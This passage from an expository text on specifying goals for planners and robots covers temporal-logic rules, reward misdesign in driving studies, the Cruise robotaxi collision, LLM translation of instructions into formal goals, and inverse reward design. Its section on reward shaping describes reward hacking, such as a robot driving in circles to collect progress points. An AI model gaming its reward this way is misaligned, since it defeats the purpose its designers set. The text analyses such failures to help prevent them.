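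Halder and colleagues reply in one sentence that, in engineering practice, either experts write the formulas or programs derive them from data. That answers the worry about passengers, who will never see a formula, but not the finding about the experts, and a formula derived from data needs a competent reader even more. A better defence is that the task was hard, because judging every plan that a formula permits takes more than understanding the formula. Siu and colleagues found higher scores when they reanalysed an earlier study in which people with training only had to say whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the earlier study, still found common misunderstandings of linear temporal logic, and it warns that when a user writes the wrong property, "the tool will blindly apply this property".

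The published formula for the ambulance rule in Halder and colleagues' list requires that whenever an ambulance is close, the car is slow and "is-shifted-to-left". In their account of the junction test, however, the car shifts to the right to let the ambulance pass. The label may be a misprint or follow a convention in the program code, but a reader can't tell which from the formula.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example plans alongside a specification, asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, and training them to look for ways a rule can fail. A tool called STL Debugger already provides examples. Its user writes a formula, looks at plotted or animated examples of what it means, and revises it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool helped even the paper's own team, who have backgrounds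 in logic, when they were formalising dangerous traffic scenarios from an international standard. This is one team's experience, not a controlled test, but it fits what Siu and colleagues saw, since a formula that permits a losing plan is easier to reject when the user can see that plan.

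## How a plan can meet its goal and still be wrong

Although anyone can read the numbers on the park's cost map, the route through the tulips still has the lowest total cost. To prevent similar routes, someone has to work out which part of the planner's information was at fault. A camera may have misread the ground, or nobody may have set a penalty for crossing tulips, and fixing one of these problems won't fix the other.

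### Five faults

Any of five faults could send the delivery robot through the flowerbed:

| Fault | How it could happen in the park |
|---|---|
| Something left out of the goal | Nobody sets a price for crossing flowers. |
| A proxy in place of the outcome | The robot earns a reward for driving on level ground, because a robot on level ground is usually harming nothing. |
| A wrong trade-off | The park sets a price of 1.5 per flowerbed cell, less than the flowers are worth to it. Crossing then costs 12 and the path costs 14. |
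| A wrong model of the world | The goal penalises crushed flowers, but the planner's model predicts that they spring back after a wheel has passed. |
| A wrong state estimate | The program that interprets the camera images mistakes the flowerbed for paving. |

Omissions, proxies and wrong trade-offs are faults in the goal. A wrong model or state estimate can spoil a plan even when the goal is perfect. If the planner would still choose the same plan with an exact state estimate and a model that predicted every effect of its actions, the goal is at fault.

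In the park, telling the planner about the tulips would change nothing, because no term in its cost function depends on them. The fault is therefore an omission in the goal, since nobody chose the default penalty for the flowerbed cells. If the park had considered the flowers and set the penalty too low, it would only need to correct that penalty. After an omission, it should also look for other things that still have the default penalty, such as a picnic blanket.

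The crushed tulips are a side effect. Most side effects are harmless, such as a robot warming its motors or startling pigeons as it crosses a park, and nobody could list them all in advance. But a goal that omits an effect "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, as Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016. A penalty for a side effect also works only if the planner can predict the effect. In STRIPS, nobody had listed scratches among the effects of pushing a box, so a goal that prohibited scratches would not have prevented them. Some planners instead penalise side effects in general or try to infer what the person left unsaid.

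### Rewarding a sign of success

Proxies are especially common in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A program rewarded only for reaching the destination learns very little at first, because a car that steers at random almost never arrives. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way for behaviour they expect to help, which is called reward shaping.

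Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 in which programs learned to drive this way. They developed eight checks for a reward function, covering reward shaping, disagreement with people's preferences, tolerance of risk, loopholes, missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete published descriptions. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Cars were rewarded for behaviour that usually, but not always, accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

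Progress is hard to reward directly, so many papers use speed or distance travelled as a proxy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a car can then earn the reward while driving away from its destination. Measuring progress along the route solves that problem, but it can still give a bad service the same score as a better one. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

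Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a program earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the goal. Knox and colleagues dislike both names because the terms imply that the program is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward function. A common form is driving in circles. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and loses nothing for moving away. It can drive 10 metres forward and 10 metres back, earning 10 points a lap, for as long as its battery lasts.

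One of the 19 papers describes a milder case, in which Jaritz and colleagues trained cars to race in a video game. The reward favoured staying near the centre of the track. The cars did not find the best trajectories, partly, the team thought, because they always tried to stay in the centre. Such a car looks competent, unlike a robot that circles, and only someone who knows a better line through the bends would notice the problem.

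Designers can shape rewards without creating loopholes of this kind. In potential-based shaping, they give each state s a number Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the destination, and change the reward r for moving from s to s′ into

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. With γ = 1, the robot in the example gains 10 points on the way forward and loses 10 on the way back, so a lap adds nothing to its score. With γ below 1 and no time limit, the added rewards cancel from one step to the next and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route from there. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved that such shaping leaves the ranking of all possible behaviours unchanged, provided that they share the same starting conditions.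 The shaping therefore also preserves any mistake in the original reward. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the papers with shaped rewards, and none discussed such a guarantee.

### The price of a crash

A reward function can measure the right outcomes and still weigh them badly. Knox and colleagues tested this by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions with enough published or privately supplied detail to test, seven gave the crash a higher total. This can easily happen when the function rewards progress steadily. If each percent of the route adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 20, a car that crashes at the halfway mark scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car scores 0.

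A penalty for waiting can cause the same problem. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle that loses a little reward for every second of delay. If the wait is long enough, the lost reward exceeds the collision penalty, and the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle.

A function that ranks the parked car above the crash may still tolerate far too much risk. To measure this, let G be the total reward for a drive, and let p be the probability that the drive succeeds, with every other drive ending in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

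G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose success is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Then 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. Two drives in three can end in a crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. On a 10 km route, three such drives cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and include two crashes, or one crash every 10 km. The general formula is

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

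If people want driving to be worthwhile only when there is less than one crash per million km, p / (1 − p) must be 99,999.5 on this route. The crash penalty must then be that many times the reward for success, or about 10 million instead of 50. Few people would guess this number, and trying penalties of 100 or 1,000 wouldn't bring them close to it.

None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the most cautious function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score better than a parked car. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, because Knox and colleagues multiplied the age group's rate by a published risk factor of 37 for alcohol. One of the nine functions was also for the racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. The result doesn't show how often the trained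 cars crashed, because a car can still earn more by avoiding a collision whenever doing so sacrifices little reward. The weights matter when safety has a drawback, such as a slower trip or no trip at all.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If a system that is still learning to drive crashes constantly and loses 10 million points each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the system's driving improves. Both ideas are plausible, but Knox and colleagues left testing them to later research.

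Rulebooks don't remove the question either. A strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first would keep the car parked, and a threshold requires somebody to choose the acceptable probability of a collision. Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money, and some of the figures already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and only fatal crashes count, driving is worthwhile when fewer than about one in 580,000 trips ends in a fatal crash. People who object to that figure can at least see what it is.

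### Whether reward design has improved

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults. The simplest safety term, which is still common, applies one fixed penalty to every collision, so a scrape at low speed is penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out passenger comfort. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also reports that even experts commonly design reward functions by trial and error. It cites the journal version of the paper by Knox and colleagues and another study from 2023 for this, so the claim isn't new evidence about current practice.

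Newer tools seem to help. Muslimani and colleagues devised the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function matches the preferences of someone who knows the task. The expert picks the better drive in each of several pairs. P is the number of pairs that the function ranks the same way as the expert, and Q is the number it ranks the opposite way. When there are no ties, the coefficient equals (P − Q) / (P + Q), so it runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

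The 2025 paper illustrates preferences with a function that gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above the parked car. Someone who would rather leave that car parked disagrees with the function on this pair but agrees on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. This is fairly high even though the function gets the most important comparison wrong, so a designer needs to read the list of disagreements as well as the coefficient.

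In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with advanced degrees tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw pairs of video clips, an expert's preferences between the clips, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final weights. The landers touched down on the target pad in 63% of trials for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't.

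The group without the coefficient had five people, so its average of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. The study is too small to settle how much the coefficient helps, but it shows that experienced people can examine examples, adjust weights dozens of times and still choose a reward function that doesn't produce the behaviour they want. Watching a lander trained on their weights would have exposed some of the failures, but participants could not do this before they finished.

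### The Cruise collision

Faults of perception, prediction and design can combine on a real road. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, then released both reports with parts of the engineering analysis redacted (Cruise, 2024).

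The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull out of traffic, with her still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered another stop.

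One fault occurred before the impact, in the planner's model of the world. The robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's path and did not account for what would happen if they hit each other.

The next faults were in the state estimate. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the impact as a side impact. It therefore planned to stop at the edge of the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the planner did not accept the position and drove on.

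Exponent called the misjudged impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also blames the rule that chose the manoeuvre. Cruise's software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a person. It therefore moved the car on the assumption that it had just hit somebody, and did so without waiting for the remote staff, who were connected within five seconds. Engineers say such a manoeuvre aims to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In this case, being out of traffic was a poor proxy for safety. He suspects that Cruise favoured moving because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets.

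The test from the park suggests that perception was at fault, because a planner that knew where the pedestrian was would have kept the car still. But a rule that kept the car still after any collision with a person would also have prevented the dragging, even with the same wrong estimate. Cruise's rule depended on whether the impact was frontal or from the side, which the sensors were least able to determine when somebody lay under the bumper. Koopman's diagnosis is more useful to a designer than Exponent's, because state estimates will sometimes be wrong and a rule for emergencies has to work reasonably well when they are.

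Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that the car would have remained stationary with the update (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). The updated component both detects collisions and selects the response, and Cruise did not specify which of these functions it had changed. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had since stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

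### Whether testing removes these faults

An engineer might object that all of these cases are ordinary bugs, which testing finds and removes. Some evidence supports this. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the 19 papers, probably because the designers had already caught them. All eight teams that described their methods had trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the rewards and repeated the process until they were satisfied. They would have noticed and fixed a car that circled near its starting point.

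However, this kind of testing finds only faults that somebody notices under the test conditions. Knox and colleagues warn that designers may fit a reward function to one simulator and one learning program, then use it elsewhere with unknown effects. They also suspect that teams train the final version longer than the versions they tested. Longer training usually improves the driving but also gives the program more time to find a loophole in the reward function.

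Road testing is slow when faults are rare. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once per million km, a company would need about 3 million km without a crash, and it would have to start again after a significant change to the planner. Cruise said the October collision was the first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. NHTSA later counted three pedestrian collisions with injuries in the company's data, but even three were too few for ordinary driving to test thoroughly how the cars responded to them.

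Calling these faults bugs also hides what it takes to fix them. A bug normally makes a program depart from its specification, but the seven reward functions that favoured a crash would have favoured it even in a program that worked perfectly. The objection is right that people can find such faults with little effort, since a few lines of arithmetic would have exposed these before any training. But somebody has to think of comparing a crash with a parked car, and no test can establish how many kilometres per crash are acceptable.

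The right comparison is harder to think of when the situation is strange. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A team is unlikely to write a test for an event it considers unrealistic. A rule that kept the car still until a person had looked at the scene would have covered the case even if no one had imagined how a pedestrian could end up under the car.

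## Turning ordinary language into a goal

Most people who give a robot or a software agent a task will type or speak a sentence rather than write a temporal formula or tune a reward function. A language model will often process that sentence, either translating it into a formal goal for a separate planner or planning the steps itself.

### One instruction, two routes

Suppose a parent wants to fit a shopping trip and the children's sports match into one afternoon, and adds: "Never bring the kids shopping." Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use nearly the same instruction to illustrate the translator in their planning system. The language model receives the planner's vocabulary, which consists of named objects and of predicates such as "x is at place y", along with a few worked examples. It returns a formula in the temporal logic described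 earlier:

G(¬at(kid, store))

This means the child is never at the store. A conventional planner can then treat the formula as a hard constraint and search for a plan that satisfies it. If the vocabulary cannot express a request, the translator should return no formula.

A language model given the same sentence might write the plan "Drive the children to the match, shop while they play, collect them, drive home." It plans without a formula and can draw on what its training data contained about families, including that young children need someone to look after them. But if the plan leaves the children in the car while the parent goes back into the store for milk, a checking program has no formal condition to test the plan against, so a person has to notice the problem.

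The planner with the formula would never make that mistake, but it might leave the child home alone, since the formula only covers the store. It would also reject a plan in which the child meets a grandparent at the store's café. And if the vocabulary lists two children as separate objects, a planner given a formula about one of them could still take the other to the store.

### What a validator can detect

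A translator can also write a formula that follows the rules of the notation but has the wrong meaning. F(¬at(kid, store)) differs from the correct formula by one letter, but it only requires the child to be away from the store at some moment. If the child starts the afternoon at home, the formula is already satisfied, and the plan can still take the child to the store later. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which describes a system built for this kind of translation, reports that 93.7% of the system's formulas in tests were well formed but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

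A plan validator is a program that checks a finished plan against a formal problem. VAL, the usual one for PDDL, goes through the plan step by step, confirms that each action's precondition holds before applying it, updates the state and tests the goal. It would reject a plan in which the parent pays for the groceries before reaching the store. However, it does not check whether the formal problem is right. If the goal contains the wrong formula, VAL will approve the shopping trip with the child, and if nobody listed an action's side effect, VAL will miss it just as the planner did.

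*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a planetary rover. The English instructions were to collect a soil sample from a distant waypoint and "minimize the recharge counter". The language model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote the sampling goal correctly and set the counter to zero, but left out the instruction to minimise it. The planner found a plan that passed validation with VAL, but the plan could have included any number of recharges.

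The team had added a critic to catch such omissions, a second call to the same language model that compared the English with the formal problem. It accepted the rover translation too. When the researchers checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. In one case it flagged a contradiction between a crate being "clear" and being on top of another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of it. A stronger model would probably make a better critic than gpt-4.1-mini, but the team audited only this one.

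### How often translations are right

Translation scores vary greatly with the kind of sentence. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planners to test video games. Most of these employees had never worked with PDDL. The planner's vocabulary could express only half of the goals. It could not express "jump ten times", for example, in a game whose description has no jumping. Six models from 2025 gave the right answer for 92% to 96% of the goals.

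The six models more often wrote a formal goal for a request that the vocabulary could not express (18 answers) than refused a request that it could (9 answers). The first error can be dangerous because the answer looks like a success. Given "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay", for example, a translator might write a goal of 10,000 resources and drop the time limit. An earlier prompt had produced many errors of this type, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by telling the models why a goal might be inexpressible. Their answer key is lenient about such omissions. It counts "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, although the models wrote only a goal clause, which cannot express the request for speed.

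Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. A program generated random temporal formulas and turned them into stilted English by fixed rules. Three language models then reworded the English, for a total of 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right and GPT-5.5 got 63%. When the sentences told a robot which coloured regions to visit, Opus 4.7 got 48% right.

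Accuracy fell as the formulas grew and nested more temporal operators, but sentence length had little effect. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) similarly found that models did well when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span, even if the text looked complicated. "If a pedestrian steps out, brake until the road is clear" has that form.

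The 68% probably understates how well these models handle everyday instructions, which don't resemble random formulas with dozens of parts. Some of the English was also faulty. The researchers had to correct 29% of the reworded sentences, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. On the other hand, many real requests lack the single correct formula that every sentence in this test had.

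Rosa and colleagues also tested newer models. In three simple puzzle domains where a program could check the meaning, all of Opus 4.7's final translations were correct, as were 93% to 100% of GPT-5.5's. For problems with durations, quantities and something to minimise, the automatic checks and the critic accepted 93% to 100% of the two models' translations, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version. The match had to be exact apart from the names of objects, so many of the rest may have been faithful, but the study doesn't show how many.

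Bayat and colleagues add a safeguard in which fixed rules, rather than a language model, turn the formula back into English, and the user confirms it before planning starts. A parent who noticed "eventually" where "always" should be would catch the mix-up between F and G. The team has not measured how many errors users catch, and Siu and colleagues found that English versions of formulas did not make people significantly better at judging them. The later stages were far more reliable than the translation. The system produced a working controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that the software supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

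### Proposing, checking and repairing

Many systems let the language model try again. The model proposes a plan or a formal goal, and a checker either passes it or describes what is wrong. The model revises its proposal until the checker passes it or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent in which a language model picks subgoals and a classical planner searches for the steps to reach them. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, no plan for that subgoal exists within the planner's description of the house. The language model then looks for the cause. For example, the subgoal may place an object on a cupboard when the description only allows objects to be inside one. The language model then changes the predicate, and the planner searches again.

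*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested how the wording of the rejection affects plan repair in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. Models repaired their plans much more successfully when the checker named the faulty command and listed the commands that were possible at that point. Naming the faulty command without listing alternatives was not enough.

A model that checks its own work is a weaker safeguard than an external check. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two across arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-correction without outside information gave mixed results and often made answers worse, while feedback from an external or stronger source helped in every comparison listed. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites the same pattern for planning, where the gains came from a sound external verifier.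 Some of these comparisons used models as old as GPT-4, so today's models may correct themselves better. But a model that misreads an ambiguous instruction would still be likely to misread it the same way when checking its work.

An unreliable checker can make results worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes how a checker can reject a valid plan and then pass a version that the model broke while trying to fix it. Something similar may have happened in Rosa and colleagues' work, where 67% of gpt-4.1-mini's first attempts at one set of 60 problems matched the reference, but only 57% did after the repairs.

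People can also give the checker conditions that don't depend on the translation. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) uses a language model to turn driving goals into logical rules, then tests each rule for contradictions with existing rules and violations of required safety properties. A mistranslated rule that would let a car pass too close to a cyclist fails the check if someone has already specified the minimum distance. So far this is a proof of concept with two driving scenarios.

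### Language models that plan by themselves

Researchers used to justify keeping a separate planner on the grounds that language models could not plan. Fouilhé and colleagues still rely partly on that argument, but it no longer holds for the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition and used VAL to discard invalid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them without any tools. The best conventional planner, a winner of the 2023 competition, solved 234 with half an hour per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

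Memory of similar puzzles explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. In the four it did not recognise, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the original names.

How much a separate planner helps now depends on the language model. On an easier collection of problems called PlanBench, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that GPT-5.4 did much better when it wrote PDDL for a planner than when it planned alone, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. Conventional planners also cost far less to run and are still better at finding the shortest plan. When a conventional planner cannot solve a problem, it returns no plan, whereas a language model may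 return several hundred plausible steps with an impossible one in the middle. VAL would find that step, but only if someone has described the actions formally.

Work on robots often has only part of such a description, or none. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (August 2026), Ellis, Tran and colleagues had language models write missions for an underwater vehicle that inspects wind turbines. The models received a structured list of the vehicle's abilities, the requirements of each mission and the preconditions of each action. An operator can ask for changes to the plan and approve or edit each command as the vehicle carries it out. The team compared three open models that ran on a laptop, with five runs per setting, and tested execution only in simulation.

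GPT-OSS, the best of the three models tested, wrote five workable plans for a simple inspection, though two had redundant or contradictory steps. When the mission also included testing anodes, the metal blocks that protect a structure from corrosion, only two of its five plans would have succeeded, and the other two models produced none that would. The list of requirements helped GPT-OSS recognize that a vehicle without the arm needed for anode testing could do only part of the mission. It judged this correctly in all five runs with the list and in two of five without it. These are small samples from models well behind the best available, and the team did not measure whether an operator's edits would have saved the failed plans.

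One of the recorded errors came from the wording of the instruction. The operator asked the vehicle to "identify anodes which can then be tested", and GPT-OSS sometimes concluded that it should find the anodes but not test them. Ellis and colleagues counted this as over-reasoning, but the instruction can be read that way.

### Goals that nobody stated

Even a perfect translator would miss whatever the person left out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. It instead pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The customer misunderstood what the chatbot would do, so they saw no need to mention the date or the card.

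Their study, from November 2026, turned this situation into 500 planning problems. In each, the researchers removed some of the person's goals from the description given to the robot and gave the imaginary person false beliefs about the starting situation. A language model received both descriptions and the plan the person expected, and had to name all of the person's goals. The expected plan contains clues. For example, if it includes calibrating a camera, the person probably wants a photograph.

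None of the models asked a question unprompted, but their instructions were to name the goals, so this shows little about how they would behave in an open conversation. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the small open models tested, found the complete set of hidden goals in 15% to 56% of problems, depending on the domain.

The researchers then told the models to ask questions first and had another language model play the person. This helped Gemma-4-26B in all five domains, most of all in a block-stacking task, where its success rate rose from 18% to 55%. Qwen improved noticeably only in that task and got slightly worse in two others. Both models also more often added goals that the person did not have, and for Qwen the share of such answers rose from 11% to 36%. Some of the simulated person's replies were wrong, which may explain part of this increase. A real customer would know which card to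 use, but might not mention it unless the chatbot asked about payment methods.

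## Planners that treat the stated goal as incomplete

A chatbot that treats its instructions as complete has no reason to ask about payment methods. Some researchers have built planners that treat the stated goal as evidence about the intended one. When the evidence leaves part of the intended goal unclear, such a planner can choose a cautious plan, ask the person, or try to change as little as possible.

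### Inferring what the designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on the observation that people write reward functions with particular situations in mind. In its example, an imaginary designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She considers only maps of dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that works on them. When the robot later encounters lava, her function gives lava some value, but only by accident. Any other value would have produced the same behaviour on her maps.

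The method takes the function Alice wrote, called the proxy, and works out how probable it is that she wanted each of many other functions. It uses these quantities:

- M is the environment she had in mind.
- φ is a list of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain, for the route the robot takes in M when it follows the proxy. (If the route varies, φ is the average.)
- w is a list of weights, one per feature, that she might really have wanted. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives w·φ, the reward of that route according to w.
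- β is a number for how good the planner assumes she is at choosing a proxy.
- P(w) is the probability of w before anyone looks at the proxy.

If Alice wanted w, the method assumes that she chose her proxy with probability exp(β w·φ) / Z(w). Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, each with the features of the route it would have produced. A proxy is therefore likely if w rates the resulting behaviour highly compared with what other proxies would have achieved. Bayes' rule turns this around:

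P(w | proxy, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ) P(w) / Z(w)

Computing Z(w) exactly takes too long because every possible proxy needs its own planning run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it with either a sample of proxies or a shortcut that treats the proxy as β demonstrations of good driving.

In the park example, suppose the designer had tested the delivery robot only in a place with a 14-cell path, an 8-cell lawn and no flowers. Her penalties, which are weights with the sign reversed, sent the robot along the path, so φ is 14 path cells, 0 lawn cells and 0 flowerbed cells. To keep Z(w) short, suppose also that her only alternative was a set of penalties that would have sent the robot over the lawn. If she wanted a penalty of 2 per lawn cell, the lawn route would have a total penalty of 16, compared with 14 for the path. With β = 1, the probability that she would choose the penalties she did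 is then e⁻¹⁴ / (e⁻¹⁴ + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.88. If she wanted a penalty of 1 per lawn cell, the lawn route's total would be 8 and the probability would be only about 0.002. A planner that initially assigned equal probability to the two lawn penalties now assigns 99.7% to the penalty of 2. With β = 0.1, which assumes a much less reliable designer, it assigns 61%.

Neither route crosses any flowerbed cells, so the flowerbed's cost drops out of the calculation. Each possible cost is exactly as probable as it was before the designer wrote anything, and the default of 1 on the cost map carries no information.

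### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about the cost doesn't by itself keep the robot off the tulips. Suppose the planner considers costs of 0.5, 1 and 3 per flowerbed cell equally likely. The average is 1.5, so crossing has an expected cost of 12, and a planner that minimises expected cost still drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty.

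They used risk-averse planning instead. The planner samples weights from the posterior, scores each route using the sampled weights that are worst for that route, and picks the route with the best worst-case score. In the park, the worst-case score is 8 × 3 = 24 for the flowerbed and 14 for the path, so the robot takes the path even though no one has told it about tulips.

The planner can compute the worst case over a whole route or separately for each step. Computing it for each step worked better, because a single set of sampled weights then doesn't have to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once. The planner also needs a reference point, because adding the same features to every route can change which one has the best worst case, though it never changes which has the highest expected reward. The robot's average behaviour in the training environment worked best of the reference points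 the team tried.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid that they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The team counted how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot receives | Why lava is a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A label for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight for lava is arbitrary |
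| Reward hacking | Labels from two sensors that agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell and no labels | The team fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain |
| Classifier | A program's guess at dirt, grass or target | The program has no label for lava |

With terrain labels, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often drove into it. Results were similar with raw observations, the most impressive of the four conditions because neither the designer nor the robot had a category for lava. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target. The planner then had no sign that the cell was unfamiliar.

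These tests favour caution, because lava was the only new thing on the maps and the team measured only whether the robot entered it. The tests also involved no human designers. The program picked proxies at random in the first two conditions and used a fixed set of weights in the others.

### Three weaknesses of the inference

A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Liampas (2023) calls this "blindness to success" in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. If the park replaced the flowerbed with a smooth track for robots, the cautious robot would still take the long way round. The detour is a small loss compared with crushed tulips, but this caution would matter much more for an ambulance, or for a robot in a place where every route crosses something new.

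The method also depends on which features the robot measures. With only lidar, the robot could not tell the flowerbed from the path, and the planner would have no uncertainty about the reward for crossing the flowerbed. A camera would show the difference, but the method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubt that any weighted sum of red, green and blue values would represent what people want from different terrains.

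A third weakness is that the method assumes the designer chooses nearly the best proxy for the environments she considered and that her mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose one test park did have a flowerbed, but she was watching only whether the robot kept off the lawn. If the robot drove through the flowers and she left the proxy unchanged, the planner would infer, with some confidence, that she didn't mind. The method protects people in situations they never considered, but it can make matters worse when they considered a situation carelessly.

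Some evidence suggests that the model fits real people. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several environments and used the same kind of inference to combine them. They compared this with the usual method of tuning one function for all the environments together, using a grid and a robot arm. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret, which is the reward a plan loses compared with the best possible plan, in environments the participants had not seen. In the grid study, however, participants saw the correct route and had to write a function that reproduced it, so the study tested how well people can turn a known preference into numbers and gives little evidence about what they forget.

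### Asking about side effects

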